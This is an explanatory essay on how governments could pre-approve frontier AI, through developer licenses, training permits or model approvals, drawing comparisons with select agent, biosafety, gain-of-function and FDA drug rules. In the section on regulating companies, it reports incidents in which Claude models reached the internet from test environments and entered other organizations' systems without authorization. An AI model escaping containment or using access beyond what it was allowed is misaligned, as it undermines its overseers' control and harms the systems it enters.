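# Licensing AI developers, permitting training runs or approving models: what a government could authorize in advance

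## What advance approval is and how to identify its object

Advance approval, or pre-approval, is a rule that something may not lawfully go ahead until an authority permits it. Governments apply it to new medicines and to some research on dangerous pathogens. Since 2023, several legislators and researchers have proposed it for frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The proposals disagree about the object of approval, which is the thing that must be approved. It could be the company that builds the models, the training of a model, or a finished model that the company wants to release.

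A driver's license attaches to a person, who may then make any number of trips in any number of cars. A parade permit attaches to an event, a single march at a set place on a set day. Type approval, the European procedure for new car models, attaches to a design. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an authority certifies that a "type of vehicle" meets the technical requirements, and the manufacturer can then build and sell that type in quantity. A parade of new cars would need all three approvals, because licensed drivers still need a permit to close a street, and neither the licenses nor the permit would make an unapproved car legal.

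The AI counterparts are a developer license, which an organization holds for a class of its future work; a training permit, which authorizes one described training run or project; and a model approval, which authorizes the release or use of one trained model.

### What happens if the authority stays silent

Many rules involve an authority early in a project without requiring its consent. To distinguish them from pre-approval, suppose that the applicant files the papers and the authority never answers. Under pre-approval, the project stays unlawful. A carmaker that hears nothing has no certificate and cannot sell the car. Under a notification rule, the applicant only has to tell the authority, so the project goes ahead, sometimes after a waiting period. If the authority has a power to block, the project is lawful unless the authority acts to stop it, so it goes ahead here too. After-the-fact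 liability may require no filing at all, and a court decides who pays for harm after it has happened.

US chemicals law has been on both sides of this distinction. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a new chemical could enter the market if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took no action, so the scheme combined notification with a power to block. Congress changed that in 2016. EPA's slides on the new law, *The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016), explain that the agency must now make a determination about each new chemical before it enters the market. The statute, as published by GovInfo, requires both a notice at least 90 days before manufacture and the agency's determination. Understaffing at the agency therefore now delays new chemicals, whereas under the old law it would have let them through. The determination need not be favorable,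 though. Of the four possible findings, only "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" comes without an order, and the agency's responses to the others can include testing requirements, limits on use or a ban.

A deadline for the authority does not by itself determine whether an unanswered application counts as approved. According to the National Park Service's *Demonstrations* page, the agency must issue or deny a permit for a march within 10 business days of a complete application, and the organizer must carry the signed permit during the event. An organizer who receives no answer therefore has no signed permit to carry. Washington, D.C., has had a different rule. The ACLU (2018), a civil liberties group, described permits there as "deemed granted" unless officials refused them within 24 hours, and added that a court order required this.

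European law makes deemed approval the default for service businesses. Under the European Union's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), an application that gets no response in time counts as granted, unless an overriding public interest justifies another arrangement, such as treating silence as a refusal that the applicant can challenge in court. The directive counts both versions as authorization. In practice, deemed approval is closer to notification with a waiting period, because an application can be approved without any official having read it. Under the directive's recitals, prior authorization is justified only where inspection afterwards would not be effective, given the dangers of having no prior check.

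"Registration" is the least reliable of these terms. It means entry in an official list, which amounts to a license only if the authority can refuse or withdraw the entry. In the European car rules, "registration" is an authorization to put an individual approved vehicle on the road. Elsewhere it may be only record-keeping. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, discussed a registry in which a developer would have to enter a model before anyone could lawfully use, sell or buy it. They favored it as a way for the government to see what developers were doing, and thought training licenses would be harder to implement. Their registry would be the lighter option only if the registrar had to accept every complete filing, because a registrar with discretion to refuse would in effect be approving models.

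### Why the word "license" does not reveal the object

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" to include any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission" (5 U.S.C. 551(8)). This breadth suits the statute, which deals with the procedure an agency must follow when it grants, refuses, amends or revokes a permission. The object of the permission hardly matters for that purpose. The definition covers a pilot's certificate (a person), a permit for a march in a national park (an event) and the certificate for a new aircraft design (a product).

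Writers on AI also use "license" for several kinds of approval, so someone who supports "AI licensing" could have any of them in mind. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith 2024) sketches a scheme in which Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would apply for a second license to develop a model there and a third to deploy it. The object of the first license is a site, the object of the second is a development project, and the object of the third is a finished model. The paper also allows for a single license, granted before development begins, with requirements that continue through training and deployment.

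Descriptions of older regimes can be loose too. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) calls the chemicals rule a ban on making new substances without a "license", but under that rule the EPA decides about a substance or a significant new use of one and does not license chemical companies.

### Trigger, object, condition, remedy

A pre-approval rule has four parts, and disputes about licensing often arise because people are looking at different ones. The trigger is the test that decides who or what the rule covers. The object is what the authority authorizes. The conditions are what the applicant must show or do to get and keep the authorization. The remedy is what the authority can do when someone breaks the rule. In the national parks, for example, the object of a demonstration permit is the event, but the trigger is mainly the size of the group.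 A group of 25 or fewer can use a designated area without a permit if it brings no stage or sound system.

The parts of a single law can apply to different things, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country's AI statute covers every company with annual revenue above $2 billion. Each company must get the technology ministry's approval for each new model before customers can use it. The company submits test results and proof that it protects the model from theft. If it releases a model without approval, the ministry may suspend the whole company from selling AI services for six months.

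The object of approval under this rule is the model, because the ministry decides whether each model may be released, not whether a firm may be an AI developer. A newspaper might still call it a licensing law for big AI firms, since the rule applies only above a revenue threshold and penalizes the company. A startup with revenue of $50 million could release an equally capable model without approval. This gap is a defect in the revenue trigger, so changing the object of approval would not fix it.

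Real rules also mix the parts. Before a European authority approves a type of car, it checks the manufacturer's arrangements for making every car match the approved design. Afterwards it tests samples from production, at least every three years unless another interval applies. The approval of a product therefore includes conditions on an organization. The authority must also refuse a design that meets every technical requirement if it finds that the design still poses a serious safety risk.

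Smith considered a similar mixture for AI, in which a developer would need a license only to deploy a model, but the license would depend on how the developer had trained it. A company that expected to apply would have reason to train carefully. But the authority would make its first decision after training ended, too late to prevent a theft or an accident during the run.

### Three questions that locate the object

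*What does the applicant describe in the application?* California, in effect, examines the would-be driver. According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, applicants take a knowledge test without using a phone or the handbook, and first-time applicants must also show that they can drive safely. A parade organizer describes a plan. According to the D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court, the Park Service's form asked for the organizer's name and the event's date, time, duration, place, expected number of people and equipment. But the grounds for refusal concerned the event, such as a clash with an earlier booking or likely damage to the park. A European carmaker submits drawings, data and photographs of a type of vehicle, and the authority can demand access to the vehicle's software.

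*What new event requires a new application?* For a driver, it is mostly the passage of time. Under new EU rules, according to a European Parliament summary, a car license lasts 15 years and renewal involves a medical check. A driver doesn't need a new license for a new journey or another car of the same class. A parade organizer needs another permit for the next march. Car manufacturers keep altering their designs, and they must report any change to the details on file. If no test needs repeating, the authority revises the file. If the change calls for further tests or alters the certificate itself, the authority can extend the existing approval. If an extension cannot cover the change, the manufacturer must apply for a new approval. A manufacturer that one country has refused also cannot get around the refusal by relabeling the same design and applying in another. AI developers revise their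 products constantly too, so any model approval would need some similar way to sort changes.

*What does the authority withdraw when it revokes an approval?* A driver can lose the right to drive altogether, either for an offense or, under the European Union's rules on disqualification, for no longer meeting minimum standards of fitness. A carmaker whose production stops matching the approved design can lose the approval for that type, but keeps its approvals for other types. If the approval becomes invalid for only one variant, it remains valid for the rest of the type. Revoking an organizer's permit for a march affects only that march.

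The answers to all three questions indicate that the object of approval under the invented AI law is the model. The application describes a model, a second model needs a second application while a change of chief executive does not, and revocation removes permission for one model. The six-month suspension is a penalty on the company, because it takes away a freedom to trade that the ministry never granted. The Administrative Procedure Act likewise lists fines, prohibitions and the revocation of a license as separate kinds of sanction. If the three answers differed, the law would probably contain two authorizations, as Smith's scheme does for data centers and models.

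### The AI terms that rules depend on

A trained model consists largely of weights, a very long list of numbers that someone can copy or steal. The weights start out random, and a training run is the computation that uses huge amounts of data to adjust them until the model is useful. "Training run" also covers later computation that changes the weights substantially. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, to suit it to a task or change its behavior, and usually takes far less computing.

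The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses (FLOP). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵, a tenth of that. A developer can estimate the number before the run starts, but *Legal Considerations* points out that nobody can generally measure a model's capabilities until after training. A training permit therefore almost has to be triggered by computing, cost or some other input, while a model approval can also depend on test results.

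An approval scheme needs a separate rule for fine-tuned models. The final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as another covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. An approval scheme could use a similar threshold to determine when a changed model needs a new application, but the threshold would not cover inexpensive changes that made the model more dangerous.

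Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier model" in the policy literature. The first, which is the ordinary sense and the one that applies here, is a model at or beyond the current cutting edge, so which models qualify changes as the field advances. The second is any model above a set level of risk, which over time includes models well behind the leaders. A fixed FLOP threshold fits the first meaning badly. As budgets grow, it covers models that are no longer at the cutting edge, and as training methods improve, it can miss capable models that needed less computing.

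Deployment means putting a model to use. In Smith's examples, a developer deploys a model publicly by giving customers access through a website or programming interface, or by uploading the whole model for anyone to download. Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model before or without public release, for instance to write the company's code or help with its research. A rule that requires approval only for release does not cover internal deployment, and a permit limited to the training run may have expired before it starts.

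## How select agent registration, biosafety review and drug approval work

US authorities already approve organizations, activities and products in biology and medicine, and a single project can need all three kinds of approval. An institution needs a certificate to keep certain dangerous pathogens, a scientist at a federally funded university needs consent for many genetic engineering experiments, and a drug company needs approval for each new medicine it sells.

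### Select agents: a certificate for an institution

In 2002, after the 2001 anthrax letters, Congress ordered controls on "select agents and toxins", pathogens and poisons that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The main rules, 42 CFR 73 (eCFR, *Select Agents and Toxins*, 2005), cover Ebola and smallpox viruses, the anthrax bacterium and ricin, among others. Parallel rules, 9 CFR 121 and 7 CFR 331, cover threats to livestock and crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service run the program jointly.

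A laboratory of any size must register if it possesses anything on the select agent list. The list includes SARS-CoV, which caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. It doesn't include SARS-CoV-2, which causes COVID-19, unless someone has deliberately added virulence genes from SARS-CoV. For some toxins, the requirement applies only above a certain amount, which varies with potency. A lead scientist can hold up to 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering, but only 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample is exempt from registration if it reports the finding, secures the sample and, normally within seven days, destroys it or sends it to a registered laboratory.

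Everyone else needs a "certificate of registration" before possessing, using or transferring a listed agent. Despite the name, this is a license, because the government can refuse, suspend or revoke it. If the government doesn't respond to an application, the institution may not possess the agent.

The institution first designates a Responsible Official with the authority to enforce the rules there. This person must be physically present at the site and ensure that every registered space is inspected once a year. The institution then sends a single application to one of the two agencies.

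The FBI then searches electronic records for anything that would bar the institution, the people who own or control it, or the Responsible Official. Government agencies and accredited public universities are exempt from the checks on the institution and its owners. Every individual who will have access to an agent also needs approval after an FBI check, and "access" includes the ability to gain possession. A technician with a key to the freezer would need approval even if the job never involved opening it. Each individual's approval lasts at most three years.

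The institution must also write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, based on the risks at its own site. The agencies can make the certificate conditional on these plans and on an inspection. Requirements are stricter for more dangerous agents. For "Tier 1" agents, whose misuse poses the greatest risk, guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must hold an intruder until they do. Anyone with unescorted access to smallpox virus needs a Top Secret clearance.

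A certificate is valid for at most three years and covers only named agents, specific activities and one physical location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings. The institution must get an amendment approved before it adds an agent, changes the work it does with one, replaces its Responsible Official or changes owners. Shipping an agent to another registered laboratory requires a separate authorization, which lasts 30 days but lapses immediately if any of the facts supporting it change.

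Even so, some work falls outside it. The regulations list three "restricted experiments" that need separate approval from the Secretary of Health and Human Services:

- deliberately giving a select agent resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire the resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control
- making DNA with the genes for an exceptionally lethal toxin, one that kills half of the test animals at a dose below 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight
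- creating hybrids of SARS-CoV and SARS-CoV-2 by adding virulence genes from one to the other.

The laboratory submits a written request with supporting scientific information and receives a written decision, which can impose conditions. If the laboratory breaks the rules, the Secretary can revoke its certificate, its approval for the experiment, or both. The restriction also applies to possessing what the experiment produces, so a laboratory cannot avoid it by acquiring a strain that someone else made.

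Inspectors can arrive without notice and copy records. Laboratories must immediately report any theft, loss or release of an agent. If the government suspends or revokes a certificate, the institution must immediately stop using the agents covered by the order, secure them and follow instructions for their disposal. It has 30 days to appeal, but a revocation stays in force in the meantime.

The Federal Select Agent Program is small enough to inspect its registered institutions often. In its latest annual report, it counted 230 of them at the end of 2024 and 196 inspections during the year. Of the institutions, 36% were academic and 17% were commercial, and most of the rest were government laboratories. Inspectors must send each laboratory a written report, with a target of 30 business days. In 2025 the program issued 164 final reports in an average of 19 business days.

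Outright refusals are rare. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approved access, and the program had barred 18 people during the year. It had 15 applications from new institutions to consider, 12 of them left over from earlier years, and approved seven. It did not suspend or revoke any certificates. It referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation, and one more institution entered a voluntary program for correcting serious problems.

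According to the Federal Select Agent Program, work in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers since 2003 and no reported illness among the general public. In 2024, laboratories filed 273 reports of releases, which include staff exposures, and none led to illness or spread. This record is consistent with effective licensing, but nobody knows what record the same laboratories would have had without it.

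Judged by the three questions in the previous section, select agent registration mainly authorizes an organization, though only at one site and for listed purposes. The applicant describes an institution, including its staff, premises, agents and kinds of work. It must apply again when the certificate expires, and changes before then require amendments. Revocation ends every project that uses the agents in question, however safe each project was.

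### Biosafety review: consent for an experiment

Biosafety review in the United States is mainly a condition of research funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, publishes the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, which cover genetic engineering and related work. In a comparison with a proposed replacement, NIH (2026) calls the Guidelines "a term and condition of award". An institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research must apply them to all its research of this kind, including experiments paid for by private donors. A company without NIH support can ignore them unless another funder or a local law imposes them.

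This is a weaker form of pre-approval than the select agent rules. A university scientist who starts an experiment without approval violates the terms of the university's NIH funding, which NIH can then suspend or end. That threat is probably as effective as a legal ban for a university that depends on NIH grants, but it has no force for a privately financed laboratory.

An Institutional Biosafety Committee, which each institution sets up and registers with NIH, makes most of the decisions. This registration is closer to record-keeping than to approval, although NIH checks that the committee has the right kinds of members. The committee has at least five members, at least two of whom must have no other connection with the institution.

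The lead scientist applies to the committee by submitting what the Guidelines call a "registration document". It lists the source of the DNA, the nature of the inserted sequences, the organisms that will receive and carry them, any protein the scientist intends to produce from a foreign gene, and the containment conditions. The committee then checks the containment level, the facilities and the staff's training. How much approval the scientist needs depends on the experiment.

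| Whose consent comes first | When work may start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and the committee | After both approve | Giving a microbe drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could compromise disease control; cloning genes for exceptionally lethal toxins |
| The committee, an ethics board and any other relevant regulator | After all approve | Putting engineered genetic material into human volunteers |
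| The committee | After it approves | Engineering microbes that cause human disease; growing more than 10 liters of an engineered culture |
| Nobody | As soon as the scientist notifies the committee | Working in cell culture with no more than two-thirds of the genome of certain viruses |
| Nobody | Immediately | Handling synthetic DNA that is not in any cell, organism or virus and cannot enter cells |

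The fourth row is notification. The committee still reviews the experiment, but the scientist does not have to wait.

The examples in the top row closely match two of the restricted experiments under the select agent rules. Suppose a university with NIH funding wants to make the plague bacterium resistant to an antibiotic in a way not known in nature. It needs a certificate for the bacterium and approval for the experiment from the Secretary, NIH and its own committee. A company without NIH funding needs only the certificate and the Secretary's approval. If the company chose a dangerous microbe that is not on the select agent list, neither set of rules would require anyone's consent.

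In biosafety review, a committee approves an activity. The scientist describes an experiment to the committee and must resubmit it if there is a material change to the organism, the inserted genes or the containment. If the committee withdraws its approval, that experiment stops, but the scientist's other approved work continues.

Delegating the decision to the institution leaves it to people who know the building and the staff. It also means that a university's employees judge work that brings the university money, and for most experiments no government official sees the application first. NIH has kept some decisions for itself, and at present a committee may not lower the containment level for any project without NIH's approval.

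NIH is replacing the Guidelines. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that would extend their scope to all biohazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research", according to NIH's *Request for Comment*. The policy would newly cover unmodified pathogens that cause human disease and stop covering genetically modified plants. The full committee must currently make every approval decision, but under the draft one member or a small group could approve some classes of experiment, such as work with unmodified microbes from the second-lowest of four risk groups. Committees could lower containment for that risk group themselves, but for the two highest groups NIH would still have to agree the first time.

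The draft would also require institutions to get NIH's approval. Institutions now register a committee and update its list of members every year. Under the draft, a senior representative would instead submit a written assurance that the institution will comply, along with information about its policies and procedures. Once NIH approved the assurance, it would last four years. Institutions would also have to post every incident report on a public website, including reports of minor incidents that they would no longer have to send to NIH. Today the public can obtain reports through freedom of information requests.

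Comments closed on October 19, 2026. NIH (2026) said in June slides that it planned to publish the final policy in the fall, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The Guidelines continue to apply until a final policy takes effect.

### A ban and a review body for gain-of-function research

Some experiments make a pathogen more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or evade immunity. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" and ordered a new policy. The government issued that policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on July 20, 2026. It replaces a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens and leaves the select agent regulations unchanged.

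The new policy lists seven outcomes instead of listing pathogens. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, a change in the species a pathogen can infect and resistance to useful treatments. Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes if it could also have significant negative consequences for society, and no review can authorize it. Research that only *could* produce such an outcome is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency can fund it once a review confirms that it does not meet the full definition.

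A scientist who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and an institutional review group with at least five experts analyze the risks and benefits before submitting the proposal. If a funding agency is interested, the scientist and the review group prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent, government-wide body then reviews the project, within 90 days where practicable, and sends a recommendation to the agency. If funded work later appears to meet the prohibited definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates the rules can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal funding for up to five years.

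Defining research by its outcome can cover new or unlisted pathogens that a list would miss. But someone has to predict what an experiment will do, while an inspector can simply check a freezer's contents against a list. Under this policy the applicant makes the first prediction, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists say that a project raises no such concern.

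Microbiologists have objected to the breadth of the categories. *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP news service, quoted the American Society for Microbiology's warning that shutting down such research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. As a funding rule, the policy requires institutions that receive federal life sciences money to report privately funded work in either category every year, but it only "strongly" encourages other institutions to adopt similar oversight. The ban covers designing a pathogen purely on a computer only if a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved.

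The policy was not fully in operation in late 2026. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body. Their guidance was due on November 17 according to one passage and January 16, 2027, according to another. By early December, there was no public sign that the guidance or the review body was in place. NIH said in its July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects already flagged would stay paused until it had set its own requirements, so the unfinished permit system has in practice been a moratorium for the scientists concerned.

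### Drugs: approval of a product, after supervised trials

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars companies from putting a new drug on the interstate market until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Under the original 1938 rule, an application took effect after 60 days unless the government objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. After doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, Congress changed the law in 1962. Since then, the FDA has had to affirmatively approve a drug before it can be sold, and the company has had to prove that it works as well as that it is safe. Congress made a similar change for chemicals in 2016.

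#### Permission to test the drug on people

Taken literally, the ban would stop a company from shipping an unapproved drug to the hospitals that will test it. The company therefore files an investigational new drug application, or IND, which exempts the drug from the ban for research. The application contains the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, a general plan for the research and a protocol for each initial trial. A protocol describes who can take part, what doses they will receive and how the researchers will monitor them.

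The company must then wait 30 days. If the FDA does nothing, the application takes effect and the trial may begin. Under the silence test, an IND is therefore a notification with a waiting period and a power to block, although people often speak of the FDA "approving" a trial. The FDA blocks a trial by imposing a clinical hold, for instance because volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or the application has too little information to judge the risk. Once a hold is in place, the company may not proceed until the FDA tells it that the hold is over, even if the agency misses its own 30-day deadline for replying.

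An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must also explicitly approve the trial before anyone takes part. As with most genetic engineering experiments, the required approval comes from a local board, while the federal agency can intervene. Once an IND is in effect, the company can add a trial without another 30-day wait by sending the new protocol to the FDA and obtaining the ethics board's approval, in either order.

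Trials normally have three phases, each exposing more people to the drug. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests safety, dosage and how the body processes the drug. Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in patients with the disease and for common side effects, usually in no more than several hundred people. Phase 3 gathers the main evidence about benefits and risks from several hundred to several thousand people. The FDA can put a trial on hold at any time, but it does not issue a permit for each phase. Companies often meet with the agency before starting the expensive last phase.

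#### Permission to sell it

The company then files a marketing application with all its test results, favorable or not, and the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA must refuse the application if the tests do not show that the drug is safe, if the manufacturing methods cannot preserve its quality, or if there is no "substantial evidence" that it has the effect claimed on the label. The Act defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. The FDA traditionally read this as requiring at least two convincing trials. Since 1997 the Act has expressly allowed the agency to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

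For vaccines and other biological products, the equivalent approval is called a "biologics license", even though it covers a product rather than its manufacturer. Manufacturers needed separate licenses for the product and the establishment that made it until Congress merged the two in 1997. Factory inspection remained a condition for approving the product.

The Act gives the FDA 180 days to decide, but the agency works to longer targets that it negotiates with the industry. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the target is ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review. The count starts after a 60-day check that the application is complete enough to review, so the company waits about twelve months from submission for a standard review and eight for a priority review. If the FDA misses the target, the drug remains unapproved. If the agency finds the application inadequate,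 it sends a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company can fix them and resubmit.

The FDA's drug center approved 37 novel drugs in 2022, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. These figures exclude generics, new uses of existing drugs, and most vaccines and gene therapies, which another FDA center handles. They are a poor measure of how strict the agency is, because most drugs that enter human trials fail or lose funding before the company files a marketing application.

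#### Factories and withdrawal

Anyone who makes drugs for the US market must register each factory every year and list the drugs it makes. Under FDA regulations, registration does not mean that the agency has approved the factory or its products. Unlike a select agent certificate, it only creates a record, which inspectors use to locate factories. The FDA inspects riskier factories more often, and it often inspects the factory named in a new drug application before approving the drug. If a factory does not follow good manufacturing practice, the law treats its drugs as adulterated, even if no test has found a defect in them.

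Withdrawing an approval against the company's wishes can take years. The FDA must normally give notice and offer a hearing first. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence and on condition that the company run another trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company contested it, and the approval ended only in April 2023. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend an approval at once if a drug poses an imminent hazard, as happened with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. A select agent laboratory has no comparable protection, because it must stop work while it appeals.

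A marketing application describes one drug, its intended uses and how the company makes it, so each new drug needs its own application. Unlike a select agent certificate, the approval has no expiry date. A company that wants to add a use or move production has to go back to the FDA, which classifies changes after approval by their likely effect on the drug. Withdrawing an approval takes that drug off the market but leaves the company's other approvals in place. A new drug goes through two kinds of control before it reaches a pharmacy. The investigational new drug application (IND) covers an activity, testing the drug on people, and the marketing approval covers the product itself.

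### Why each regime borrows the other two objects

A company developing a live vaccine against tularemia, an infectious disease caused by the Tier 1 bacterium *Francisella tularensis*, would face overlapping requirements. It would need a certificate to hold the bacterium, and its scientists would need FBI checks. If it took NIH money for the genetic engineering, a biosafety committee would have to approve the experiments that weaken the bacterium. Molecular biologists often insert a gene for antibiotic resistance to tell which cells have taken up new DNA, but doing so here could be a restricted experiment, depending on the antibiotic.

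If the weakening works, the company can ask the government to exclude the new strain from the select agent rules because it no longer poses a severe threat. This decision is about a product, and the eCFR text provides for a public list of excluded strains, so other laboratories can also use the strain without a certificate. If someone manipulates it in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, the controls apply again. To get the vaccine approved, the company then files an IND, runs its trials and applies for a biologics license. Once the FDA approves the vaccine, doctors who use it lawfully do not have to register as select agent laboratories, even if the strain was never excluded.

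Each regime has one main object, but it also has rules for the others to cover facts that its main decision cannot settle. Officials can certify that an institution is able to keep anthrax securely, but they cannot foresee every experiment its scientists will think of in the next three years, so restricted experiments need separate approval. The rules also exclude strains that do not need to be kept in a secure institution.

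A biosafety committee can approve a protocol that is safe as written, but whether the work is safe depends on the people who do it and the building they work in. NIH therefore requires a properly constituted committee and proposes to approve each institution's assurance as well. NIH also certifies standard combinations of a host organism and the DNA carrier used with it, much as a regulator approves a product. Scientists can then use a certified combination under lighter containment without proving its safety each time.

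The FDA needs trials on people to judge a drug, and these trials create risks long before there is a finished product to approve. Good trial results also do not guarantee that pills made later will match the ones tested. The agency therefore supervises trials through the investigational new drug application (IND) and manufacturers through inspections. It can disqualify a researcher who repeatedly or deliberately submits false data. It then re-examines the applications that contain that researcher's data and must move to withdraw any approval that the remaining data cannot justify.

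## Licensing the developer

An organization must hold a developer license before it may do a certain class of work, such as training frontier models. It can then begin new projects of that class without applying again. The application therefore describes the organization, including who owns and runs it, how it protects its model weights, how it tests its models and who inside it can stop a release. If the authority revokes the license, the developer must end every project in the class, even those without problems.

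To license AI developers, a law must forbid them to work without an authorization and let an official refuse to grant one. Many rules for developers don't do this. A law can order AI companies to write safety plans, hire auditors and report accidents without restricting what they train. Minimum wage laws are similar, since governments fine employers who pay too little but don't require them to get a wage inspector's permission before hiring staff.

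### The case for regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI rules should apply to the large companies that build the most powerful models, regardless of the size of any single model. Ball, a policy researcher, later joined the White House science office and now works at OpenAI. Ramakrishnan is a law professor.

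Ball and Ramakrishnan start by arguing that training compute is a weak measure of danger. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A few months later another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. The o1 models also did better the longer they worked on a question, and a threshold based on training doesn't count the compute used to answer.

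A rule could instead apply to any model with a specified dangerous capability. But companies would then have a reason not to look for such a capability, because finding it would bring them under regulation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use spending to identify the companies where new dangers are most likely to appear first, though spending is still no better a measure of how dangerous a given model is. The rules would then cover everything those companies build, including a model like o1-mini.

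Their next premise is that much of the danger comes from a company's conduct rather than the properties of any one model. A company might guard a powerful training method so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models of its own. It might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages its safety systems. It might own a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it, and create a risk by letting the two interact.

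A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered several incidents disclosed in 2026, which happened while companies were evaluating their models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents.

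Licensing developers is practical because few companies are at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States. Legislators who are not AI experts can follow changes in that group more easily than changes in training methods, and a regulator with few specialists can assign them where they are most needed.

The law already focuses on the firm in finance and insurance. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug law can concentrate on the product because a pill doesn't normally become more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A widely used AI system resembles the bank's product more than the pill, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring and defenses against new attacks.

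### Who falls below the threshold

Ball and Ramakrishnan drafted an illustrative rule that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. A company might try to stay below that threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as banking law's tests of common control, and that evasion would be easy to notice in such a small industry.

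If dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop, a company far below the threshold could build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large companies might then be inadequate, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for the risks from models behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty. They still think the largest developers would need separate rules, because new kinds of risk would appear in their models first.

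Select agent registration avoids this gap by covering any laboratory that holds a listed pathogen, whatever its size. The AI equivalent would be a license that anyone must hold to train or possess a sufficiently capable model, but that would bring back the problem of deciding which models qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a compromise in which training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations brings the whole company under the rules. This would cover a lean company with one very large model, but not a company that had only a model like o1-mini.

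A research laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it has anything to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft rule would cover that laboratory because it uses a spending threshold, but the revenue thresholds in the new state laws would not.

### What it would take to get from coverage to a license

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument concerns which companies the rules should cover and what the duties should focus on. They do not endorse licensing or any other specific duty. The possibilities they list range from disclosure to something like nuclear regulation, with an operating license for each site and continuous inspection. The banks and insurers in the analogy do need charters and licenses, but someone could accept the analogy and conclude only that AI companies should file regular reports.

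An argument for licensing must also assume that penalties after the event would come too late, which is plausible for stolen weights because nobody can recall every copy. It must assume, too, that officials can tell careful companies from careless ones before anything goes wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan's account makes that doubtful for now, since they stress how little agreement there is on how to measure dangerous behavior in models. An authority that doesn't yet know what good practice looks like has weak grounds for refusing an applicant. It would have stronger grounds for refusing one over poor security, because it could check who has access to the weights and how the company vets its staff. Finally, the benefits of refusing careless companies must outweigh the harm of delaying careful ones.

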